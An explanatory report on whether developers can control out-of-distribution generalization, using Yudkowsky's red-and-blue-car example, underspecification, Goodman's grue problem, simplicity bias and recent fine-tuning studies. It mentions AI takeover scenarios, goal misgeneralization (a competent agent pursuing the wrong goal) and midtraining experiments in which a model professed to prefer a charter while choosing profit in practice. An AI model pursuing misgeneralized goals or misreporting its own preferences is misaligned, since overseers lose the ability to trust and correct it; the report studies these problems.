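# Controlling out-of-distribution generalization, and whether an AI can learn to drive blue cars but not red ones

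## The claim about red and blue cars

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples, then use it on new inputs. How the model behaves on those inputs is its generalization. When the inputs differ in kind from the training examples, researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, and developers have only partial control over it. A model may apply a skill where they didn't want it, or drop a restriction they took for granted. How precisely developers can control where a model generalizes, and how much usefulness they give up in doing so, are open questions in AI safety. One pessimistic answer uses the example of teaching an AI to drive blue cars but not red ones.

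The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people, to kill everyone by default. Point 8 claims that the algorithms that best solve the problems we want solved, and that optimization finds most easily, "readily generalize" to problems we would rather the AI did not solve. As an example, he says that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because "all red-car-driving algorithms generalize to the capability to drive blue cars". From here on, this report swaps his colors, so that driving blue cars is permitted and driving red cars is forbidden.

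The general claim is weaker than the illustration. It describes only what the easiest algorithms to find tend to do, so algorithms that are harder to find could behave differently. The sentence about cars uses "can't" and "all", which rule out exceptions.

Just before point 8, Yudkowsky rejects building only weak and harmless systems, because somebody else will soon build a strong one. He thinks the world needs a "pivotal act", a single very large task, carried out with AI, that prevents anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. In his view, no AI weak enough to be harmless could do this. Point 8 is his reply to the suggestion that developers could instead build an AI that is very strong at this one task and helpless at everything else. If ability at the wanted task brings ability at unwanted tasks with it, the builders of a useful system have to run it in conditions where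 it could kill everybody, and rely on its design to keep it from doing so. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion in point 9, then argues that such a design has to keep working through a large change from safe training conditions to dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky writes in the preamble that nothing on his list is a claim about impossibility in principle. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could build an aligned superintelligence (one far beyond human ability that still does what its makers intend) in six months. He compares this to the history of activation functions, the small formulas that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that transmits training signals badly through many layers. A much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far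 better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are still missing the equivalent simple ideas and won't have decades to find them, because the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave no chance to try again.

So the "can't" in point 8 is best read as "can't, with the methods people have or are on course to have in time". A working method would count against this claim if someone applied it to a system strong enough to be useful, but a thought experiment about a conceivable driving system that fails on red cars would not.

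### The vocabulary, with a car as the example

A driving model receives camera images and outputs steering and braking commands. It contains a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an image, compares the output with what a good driver did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Let f(x; w) be the network's output on image x with weights w, y the driver's action, and L the penalty for a mismatch. Training is then a search for the w that minimizes the average of L(f(x; w), y) over the training examples. This search is the "optimization" of point 8, and an "algorithm" in Yudkowsky's sense is whatever procedure the trained network carries out, which nobody writes down or chooses directly.

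Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. A manufacturer could fine-tune a general driving model on a few thousand clips in which the correct action in a red car is to stay parked.

A feature is a property of the input that the model can use to determine its output. Examples include lane markings, the brake lights of the car in front, and the color of the hood along the lower edge of the picture. Developers collect data with some feature in mind, but the model may use another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021) repeats an example from Beery and colleagues, in which an image recognition model failed on cows standing on a beach because it had learned to rely on the grassy background as well as the animal.

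A distribution is the source of the examples, described by which inputs occur and how often. If a fleet of blue cars recorded all the driving data, red hoods have probability zero in the training distribution. Much of machine learning tests models on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Madan's Harvard thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, calls accuracy on such tests in-distribution performance and argues that pursuing it has not produced systems that, like living things, adapt easily beyond their training data. An out-of-distribution input is one that the training source would never or almost never produce. A red hood is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the blue fleet's data, even though it looks ordinary to a person.

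Inputs can differ from the training distribution in several ways at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) vary a camera-guided car's surroundings along five axes: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and the mix of other road users. They measure how well the car drives with up to three of these changed together, because they think a single robustness score hides which change made the car drive badly. The car's own paint is not among the five, presumably because nobody expects it to matter. Researchers studying OOD robustness mostly look for models that keep working when conditions change. The developer in Yudkowsky's example also wants the AI to keep driving in snow and darkness, but wants it to fail when the car is red instead of blue. Since paint color has no bearing on how to drive, better generalization across the board would make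 this developer's problem worse.

### Three situations that fit the same words

"It drives blue cars and not red ones" can be true of a system for quite different reasons.

One possibility is that the system lacks the ability to drive a red car, however anyone tries to elicit it. Yudkowsky's word "capability" makes clear that his sentence is about this case, and for paint he is surely right, or so nearly right that the exceptions are of no use. Steering, braking and judging distance are the same in a car of any color. Even if someone produced a network that could not drive when it saw a red hood, a camera filter that turned red into blue would be a trivial way to restore its driving. The argument depends on how much the two tasks share, so it is strongest for two colors of car and weakens as the tasks have less in common.

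The system may instead have the ability and not use it, which is far easier to arrange. A color sensor wired to the ignition would be enough, with no machine learning, and fine-tuning on clips of parked red cars might also work. A chatbot that declines to give instructions it could give is in the same position. These systems are restrained in their willingness, meaning what a model does when someone asks, rather than their ability, meaning what it could do if it tried. The restraint leaves the skill in place, so anyone who cuts the sensor's wire, or finds an input on which the fine-tuned refusal fails to appear, has a system that drives red cars. Yudkowsky does not deny that a restrained system could exist, and in point 9 he describes a safe AI as one that could do enormous harm but has been successfully designed not to. He doubts that anyone can make the restraint hold where it matters.

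In the remaining case, the developer had only blue cars, so nobody trained the system to drive red cars or to refuse to. After the sale, it is put in a red one. It might drive as if the car were blue, brake, or behave erratically. The important question is whether the developer could determine in advance which of these it would do.

On such unfamiliar inputs, a model can keep a skill but stop using it for the purpose it served in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that could still get through the levels under new conditions but did not pursue the coins it had been trained to collect. The paper considers this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Similarly, a model that drives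 a red car smoothly to the wrong address may be more dangerous than one that stalls whenever the car is red.

Much of the experimental work since 2022 studies what a model is willing to do, or how it behaves on inputs left out of its training data. Yudkowsky's sentence is about ability, so success in this work does not refute it, but does affect how much it matters. A developer who only needs a model not to drive red cars can use one that is able to drive them, provided it refrains reliably enough for the harm at stake. Some harms require very high reliability.

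### What other researchers made of point 8

The debate dates from the summer of 2022. On 12 August, two months after Yudkowsky's essay, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the company's alignment team had rated their agreement with each point on Yudkowsky's list, and some had added comments. They answered anonymously and spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind.

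Point 8 was among the points the team agreed with most, along with the claims that human ability is no upper bound for AI and that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. The team was split on or opposed to much of the rest. Most of the disagreement was about points such as the need for a pivotal act, which several respondents thought was the wrong way to frame the problem. Point 8 therefore had support from people who did not share the essay's overall outlook.

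The level of support is harder to judge, because some respondents rated Yudkowsky's own text and others rated a one-sentence summary. The summary of point 8 keeps the general claim about algorithms but leaves out the cars, so some respondents may have agreed only with the weaker, general claim. Krakovna also reports that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk follows from it, and that two separate ratings would have been better. In a later note she guessed that the team's views had probably stayed the same or moved somewhat toward disagreement, but she had not run the survey again, and no other group seems to have taken it up.

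The single written comment on point 8 reads "Agree (conditional on #5)". Point 5, which claims that building only a weak or narrow AI is not enough, was one of the most disputed on the list. Of the five respondents whose comments on it appear, two agreed and three disagreed. One of the three thought narrow AI might help people cooperate, and the other two thought researchers should work out how to reduce the risk with somewhat narrow systems. The condition makes sense because the amount of spillover depends on which problems "we want an AI to solve". An algorithm that solves narrow problems may have little ability to spill over to others, but if only a broad and powerful system is useful, the spillover is unavoidable.

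The same disagreement came up again four years later, with more evidence. In April 2026 "lc", a user of the forum LessWrong who says he is not an alignment researcher, reviewed the whole list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. He concluded that point 8 "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the sense that matters. He argued that AI companies spend billions of dollars on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success, and that they buy separate practice environments for separate skills. When they spend more on one skill, the model improves at that skill much faster than at anything else. Some of the gain spreads to other skills, but too little to justify the word "readily".

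A commenter whom others address as Habryka replied that lc was arguing against the wrong claim. Habryka said that one can of course train a system that excels only at chess, and that Yudkowsky never thought otherwise. The claim concerns systems that do enough useful work to change the situation. For those, Habryka held, the only known way to get far ahead in one field is to improve the model in all of them, and models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. lc asked why companies don't then train only on mathematics, which is easy to generate, and wait for skill in law and programming to follow. Habryka answered that a model trained so narrowly would overfit, meaning it would fit its practice problems too closely, and would stop improving even at mathematics.

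lc and Habryka each have a point, but they are talking about different degrees of similarity between skills. lc's evidence is about skills as different as programming and law, and it shows at most that spillover between such skills is slower than point 8 suggests. It isn't evidence against the literal case of two cars that differ in their paint. But the literal case doesn't establish that the abilities people want from AI are as similar to the ones they fear as driving blue cars is to driving red ones. Habryka thinks they are that similar for the work that matters, and he named software engineering as a skill that the companies want and that safety researchers would rather see less of. lc suggested that somebody at an AI company could settle much of the argument by stating what share of the gains from training on software shows up in other tasks. He was sure that the companies had measured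 this, but nobody in the exchange had the figure.

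## Why training examples do not say which feature matters

lc and Habryka were arguing about how far gains on one skill carry over to another. A training set cannot settle such a question by itself, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and rules that agree on the examples can disagree about everything else.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a driving model on a million clips from a fleet of blue cars. The rules "drive" and "drive if the hood is blue, and otherwise stay parked" both fit the clips. They produce the same steering and braking on every clip, so any measure of error computed from the clips is the same for both. Testing on held-out clips or adding another million from the same fleet wouldn't help, because those clips also come from blue cars.

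Let F be the set of all rules that the network can carry out under some setting of its weights, and let R(f) be the average penalty that rule f incurs on inputs from the training source. Training searches F for a rule with a small R. Let F* be the set of rules whose R is very close to the smallest possible value. F* usually contains many rules. The training problem is underspecified if two rules f and g in F* give different outputs, f(x) ≠ g(x), for some input x that the system will receive in use. The notation comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applies the term "underspecified" to the whole pipeline of model, data and testing. It points out that a pipeline that selects rules only by R has no basis for choosing within F*, even when F* contains exactly the rule the developers want.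 The choice depends on something other than the data, which researchers call the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to end up with some of the fitting rules rather than others.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a term that goes back to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree on individual inputs, but can also give the same answer based on different features. Two driving models might handle every blue car identically, so watching them drive blue cars would not reveal that one model's output depends on the car's shape and the other's on the color blue.

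### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1955, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found all of them green. Her notes seem to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald she has examined is also grue, so her notes support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald she examines after t should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. We could invent any number of similar words, each with its own prediction.

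The same trick works for cars if "to drark" means to drive when the car is blue and to stay parked when it is any other color. All million clips show people drarking, so a network that learns to drark fits the evidence. The developer in Yudkowsky's example would be happy with that network, but an ordinary manufacturer would find it unacceptable.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" counts as an artificial word depends on the language one starts from. In English, its definition mentions a particular time and the definition of "green" does not. But let "bleen" mean blue if someone examines the thing before t, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the artificial one. Because the two languages are symmetrical, no test of how a definition is put together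 can exclude "grue" for everybody. Richard Swinburne proposed a different test: anyone can see that a stone is green, but to know that it is grue one also needs to know the date. This test doesn't exclude the rule "drive only if the car is blue", because the car's color is visible in the picture.

Goodman's own solution was that when two hypotheses have the same record, we should prefer the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an account of how people actually choose, without an attempt to ultimately justify the choice. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2022) that entrenchment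 fails as a solution.

For a trained network, the more pressing problem is where the entrenchment would come from. Goodman's procedure needs a history of earlier predictions, which the emeralds don't supply. W. V. Quine thought people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection favored the sense that led to good predictions. On both accounts, the learner already prefers some features to others before it sees the evidence. A network with random starting weights has made no predictions and has no ancestors, so its preferences have to come from its design, the way its inputs encode the world, and the training procedure. Even if it somehow inherited human habits, these would favor driving over drarking, the opposite of what the developer in the example wants.

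### A blue car and two weights

A model with two weights is small enough to show the choice being made. It gives each input a score, where 1 means "drive" and 0 means "don't":

score = w_car · car + w_blue · blue

The input "car" is 1 if a car is present and 0 if not. The input "blue" is s if the thing is blue and 0 if not, where s is the strength of the color signal, which might depend on nothing more than a camera setting. There are two training examples. A blue car, with inputs (1, s), has the label 1. An empty road, with inputs (0, 0), has the label 0. The empty road scores 0 whatever the weights are, so it has no influence. The blue car gets the right score whenever

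w_car + s · w_blue = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It is satisfied by the weights (1, 0), which amount to "drive any car", and by the weights (0, 1/s), which amount to "drive anything blue". Every other point on the line through these two also satisfies it, and all of these solutions have zero training error.

Networks train by versions of gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take the error to be half the squared difference between score and label. For the blue car, the gradient is then (score − 1) · (1, s), which means that every nudge changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to s. With s = 2, a step size of 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the first step leads to (0.1, 0.2) and a score of 0.5. The second leads to (0.15, 0.3) and a score of 0.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights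 approach (0.2, 0.4). For any s, weights that start at zero remain multiples of (1, s), and only one such multiple lies on the line of solutions:

w_car = 1/(1 + s²), w_blue = s/(1 + s²).

It is the point on the line closest to zero, so gradient descent has found the smallest pair of weights that fits. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem. If a linear model has more weights than independent examples, gradient descent on the squared error with a small enough step size converges to the smallest solution, provided it starts at zero or another combination of the training inputs.

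A red car has the inputs (1, 0), so its score is w_car. A blue mailbox has the inputs (0, s), so its score is s · w_blue.

| Strength of color signal, s | w_car | w_blue | Score of a red car | Score of a blue mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the system drives whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it drives the red car when s is 0.5 and refuses when s is 2. The examples, their labels and the developer's intention are the same in both cases, but the intention is not part of the calculation. A developer who understood this could turn up the color signal, and raising s to about 10 would lower the red car's score to roughly 0.01. But that works because the model has one input for color and the developer knows which it is. In a camera image, color is mixed with everything else in the pixels. *On the Foundations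 of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls a related property of features in real networks "availability" and reports that it can outweigh how well a feature predicts the label.

The starting weights matter as much as the signal. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains that gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that has no effect on the scores of the training inputs, so an arbitrary start leads to an arbitrary solution. With s = 1, training from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), and the red car scores 1. Training from (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), and the red car scores 0. Both starting points give the blue car a score of 0 before training, as zero weights do, so testing only on blue cars would not have distinguished them.

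There is no general reason to treat the solution with the smallest weights as a sensible default. According to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), linear models often end up at this solution, but the size of its weights does not predict how well a model does on new data. In the paper's example with pictures of handwritten digits, that size was about 220 with the raw pictures and 390 after a standard preprocessing step.

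### One correction and the next gap

The natural remedy is to add a red car to the training data, with inputs (1, 0) and label 0. This forces w_car to be 0, so w_blue has to be 1/s. Only this pair of weights now fits the data, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point, so the trained model does not drive any red car.

The corrected model also gives a blue mailbox a score of 1. Before the correction, the mailbox scored between 0.2 and 0.8 in the table, so the correction made this error worse for every value of s. In this model, the red car's score and the mailbox's score always add up to the blue car's score, which training holds at 1. Lowering the red car's score therefore raises the mailbox's, and no pair of weights gives the blue car 1 and the other two 0.

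The model needs a third input to represent the intended rule. This input equals s when the thing is both blue and a car, and 0 otherwise. With a blue car and a red car as training examples, w_car is again 0, but the examples only require the weights for "blue" and "blue car" to add up to 1/s. Gradient descent from zero splits this sum evenly between the two weights, which gives a blue mailbox a score of 0.5. Adding a blue mailbox with the label 0 to the training examples removes the ambiguity that the third input introduced.

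Something similar happens in larger models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites a finding that reducing a model's dependence on one misleading feature increased its dependence on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies edits that change a misleading feature of a picture, such as its background, while keeping the label, so that a model learns not to rely on that feature. In Alavi's linear model, covering only some of the misleading features can reduce accuracy on particular groups of inputs, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. But accuracy on the worst group never falls as the edits cover more features, and deep networks he trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern. This is more encouraging than the mailbox example. However, his linear model contains a core feature that a learner should rely on, and the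 two-weight model does not, since neither "car" nor "blue" alone is what the developer means.

The problem grows with the number of features that always occur together in training. Besides being blue cars, the vehicles in the fleet might all have the same tires, drive on asphalt and go out only in daylight. With k such features and a weight for each, the blue cars still give only one equation, so the weights can change in k − 1 independent directions without affecting the training error. Each new example removes at most one of these directions, and only if it has some of the features without the others, so even a million more clips with the same combination would remove none.

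With ten equally strong features, gradient descent starting from zero weights gives each feature a tenth of the score. A car that is red but otherwise identical to the fleet then scores 0.9, and the model drives it. Yudkowsky expects this outcome, but here it happens because color is one cue among ten, not because of anything driving involves. If the developer adds this red car to the training data with the label 0, the entire score moves onto "blue", the other nine weights go to zero, and anything blue scores 1. The training examples still leave eight directions in weight space undetermined. A real developer could not write down the full list of features, since Goodman's method of inventing words yields an unlimited number of new ones.

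### Models that passed the same test

D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues investigated whether this happens in working systems. One of their introductory examples resembles the two-weight model. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine this difference, but not β or D individually. Pairs of values that fitted the early counts equally well gave predictions for the peak that were orders of magnitude apart, and the pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

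D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored about equally on held-out data from the training source, then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some specific way. If the copies' scores varied widely on a stress test, training had not determined how the model would behave on those inputs.

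Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger collection of pictures, also varied more in accuracy when the contrast was altered. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. Some alterations produced less variation than others. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation among the ResNet copies was only 0.3 points.

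The team also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every copy's scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a copy treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and likewise for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 in some copies to 0.7 in others. Accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so a model did not need the stereotypes to be accurate, and whether it learned them depended partly on the seed.

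D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with failures in which relying on the wrong feature improves training performance. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse in training, and every model trained on the same data would probably share the fault. Underspecification is a more hopeful problem, because an acceptable rule is among those that fit the training data. They conclude that steering training toward such a rule need not reduce accuracy on the original task.

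Their method finds underspecification only where the copies disagree, so they call it a conservative indicator. Agreement between copies is weak evidence that the examples settle the answer. When s is 1, for example, gradient descent from zero always gives the red car a score of 0.5, although the examples leave that score entirely open. The same problem occurs when language models are given ambiguous instructions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote ten programs for each vaguely described task. In one benchmark, all ten programs behaved alike for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague tasks, depending on the model. Comparing the programs for those tasks would not show that the instructions had more than one reading.

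### Large language models

The networks of 2020 were small by present standards. One might expect a model trained on much of what people have written to share their sense of which features matter. In Goodman's terms, that text gives the model a history in which "green" occurs far more often than "grue".

A good score on familiar data is weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on language models fine-tuned to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Eight models scored almost the same on data like the training data, but their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on eighteen experiments held out from training. The models differed in size, and the larger ones did better on the new experiments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*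 (2025) found that seeds alone can have drastic effects in small language models. When models were trained on sentences that fitted two rules of grammar, under some conditions most copies consistently followed one rule and a few followed the other.

There is direct evidence that earlier training can supply the missing preference in large models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on the same conversations, in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After the fine-tuning,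 the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because both copies were fine-tuned on the same data, this difference came from the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar experiment on models with up to 110 billion weights. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns ships to trade routes. The researchers first trained some copies on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the copies on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit lead to the same choice. When they tested the models on cases where the two conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and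 chose profit 92% of the time after the profit documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the copy with the charter documents, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The linear model behaves similarly. Ambiguous examples never change its weights along the direction that separates the two rules, so the starting weights keep their influence. Conflicting examples do change the weights along that direction, and the ambiguous examples don't reverse the change, so a few conflicting examples are enough given sufficient training. It is unknown whether the large models changed for this reason, but the results fit that explanation.

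Documents were also a weak substitute for examples that the fine-tuning left out. In a further experiment, the fine-tuning examples all favored the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, the largest model complied 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%.

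Asking the model would not have revealed which rule it had learned. In ordinary conversation, the copy trained with the 2% of conflicting examples knew the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as the copy trained without them. Baines and colleagues found the difference only by having both copies assign ships in cases where the charter and profit favored different choices.

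## Which rule a network picks when several fit

When several rules fit the training data, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In the two-weight model, this bias favored small weights. For larger networks, many researchers describe it as a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn rules with short descriptions. If they are roughly right, we can work out what a network is likely to learn about red and blue cars, and how much evidence it would take to change that.

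### Three programs that drive blue cars

We can think of the network's rule as a computer program. Program A drives any car. Program B checks the hood first, keeps the car parked if the hood is red, and otherwise runs A. Program C has no such check, but its driving procedure works in a blue car and fails in a red one.

B is only slightly longer than A, because it is A plus a color test. C has no short form. Driving doesn't depend on paint, so a programmer who wanted the driving calculations to fail in red cars would have to work color into them at many points without changing the results for blue cars. A program that simply scrambles the steering commands whenever the hood is red is B with a different output, and it still contains all of A.

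A learner with a simplicity bias should therefore find A most easily, then B, and should rarely find C. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about ability, since A and B both contain everything needed to drive a red car. It leaves open whether the network would be willing to drive one, because B does not and is only slightly more complex than A.

The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a rule's prior probability, its probability before any examples, for each extra bit (binary digit) in its description. If the color test adds 10 bits to B's description, A starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as B. Clips of blue cars don't change these odds, because both programs do the same thing in a blue car.

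Now add some clips in which the correct action in a red car is to stay parked, and suppose that 1% of all labels are wrong. If B is the true rule, a red car has the label "stay parked" with probability 0.99. If A is the true rule, that label can only be a mistake, which has probability 0.01. By Bayes' theorem, each such clip multiplies the odds in favor of B by 0.99/0.01 = 99. After n clips, the odds of B against A are

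99ⁿ / 2¹⁰.

| Clips of parked red cars | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| 1 | about 10 to 1 for A |
| 2 | about 10 to 1 for B |
| 3 | about 950 to 1 for B |

So two clips are enough to put B ahead. Each clip adds log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, of evidence for B, so a 100-bit test would need 16 clips. If 10% of the labels were wrong, each clip would favor B by only 9 to 1, and the ten-bit test would need four. The clips work best as contrast examples, which differ from the blue clips mainly in hood color, so that no other difference can explain the new label.

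C never becomes as probable as B. If C is 1,000 bits longer than A, it starts out less probable than B by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰, and clips of parked red cars don't narrow the gap because B already fits them.

The calculation's most important assumption is that a trained network behaves roughly like a Bayesian reasoner who starts with this preference for short programs. It also assumes that labeling mistakes are independent. If one confused worker labeled both red clips, the second adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The ten bits are invented, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A network's design and earlier training play the role of the language, so a test for color is short only if the network already has a usable signal for color. The comparison also leaves out other rules, such as "stay parked unless the hood is blue", that are about as short as B and fit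 the same clips.

### Evidence for and against a simplicity bias

Some of the best evidence for this last assumption comes from very small networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. This allows 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. They set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which rule the network computed each time. No procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every rule, so they estimated each rule's complexity from how much a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. A rule's frequency roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity, much as the calculation about A and B assumes.

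The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The trained networks did much better than chance when the correct rule was simple. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the bias toward simple rules and made the networks considerably worse at learning them. A Bayesian calculation from the measured prior also reproduced the main trends in the rules the networks learned.

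The bias has to be strong because there are so many complex rules. Each extra bit halves the probability of a single rule but doubles the number of rules. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues conclude that the two effects cancel exactly. In the driving model, A's lead of 1,024 to 1 is over one particular ten-bit exception. There can be about 1,024 such exceptions, so A has no such lead over all of them together. The blue clips rule out any exception that would stop a blue car in an ordinary situation, but not those for situations the fleet never encountered.

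The bias toward simple rules varies between networks. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) repeated an earlier experiment with random weights and found that the result depends heavily on the activation function, the spread of the weights and the number of layers. In one setting, 10,000 random networks each produced a different rule, so there was no sign that they favored a few simple ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats the bias as adjustable through the activation function and argues that it is not always desirable.

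Not every simple rule is likely to appear in a network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that common network designs favor outputs that vary slowly as the input changes, even without gradient descent. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that random deep networks tend to compute rules that are insensitive to large changes in the input, and such rules are simple by many measures. This could matter for B, because a color test is short to write down but reverses the output when only the hood changes color. It might therefore be harder for a network to learn than its length suggests.

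Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the trade-off between simplicity and fit more directly. They treat learning as compression, in which a rule has a total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N · (average bits per example to correct its predictions),

where N is the number of training examples. This is the same arithmetic as before. A needs about 6.6 bits more than B to account for each parked red car, so B becomes the cheaper rule at the second one. If only one clip in a thousand shows a red car, B becomes cheaper after about 1,500 clips.

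In their experiment, networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. A network could use the digit's shape, its color, or a watermark at the edge of the picture. Color was simpler to learn than shape but less reliable. The watermark predicted the answer well, but it came in many patterns that the network had to memorize. When the alternative to shape was color, networks relied on color if they had few examples and on shape if they had more. When the alternative was the watermark, they used shape until there were enough examples to make learning the patterns worthwhile, then switched to the watermark. More data helped when the alternative was color but did harm when it was the watermark, which would be no use in pictures from a new source. The dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with those the theory predicted.

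The agreement is impressive, but it comes partly from how Marty and colleagues measured simplicity. They estimated a rule's description length from how quickly a network learned it when only the relevant feature was informative. The experiment therefore shows that networks adopt rules they can learn quickly, which may not be the rules a person would find simple. The theory also predicts abrupt switches, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features in between.

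### Shortcuts and textures in image networks

Image recognition researchers studied this bias for years before anyone applied it to AI safety. They call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the labels in the training data but not in other data, like the grass behind the cows. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple rule that appears to solve one probably relies on a shortcut.

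Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme the preference can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard networks learned to classify the pairs from the digit alone, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later found a similar dependence on a small part of the available information in models trained on real photographs.

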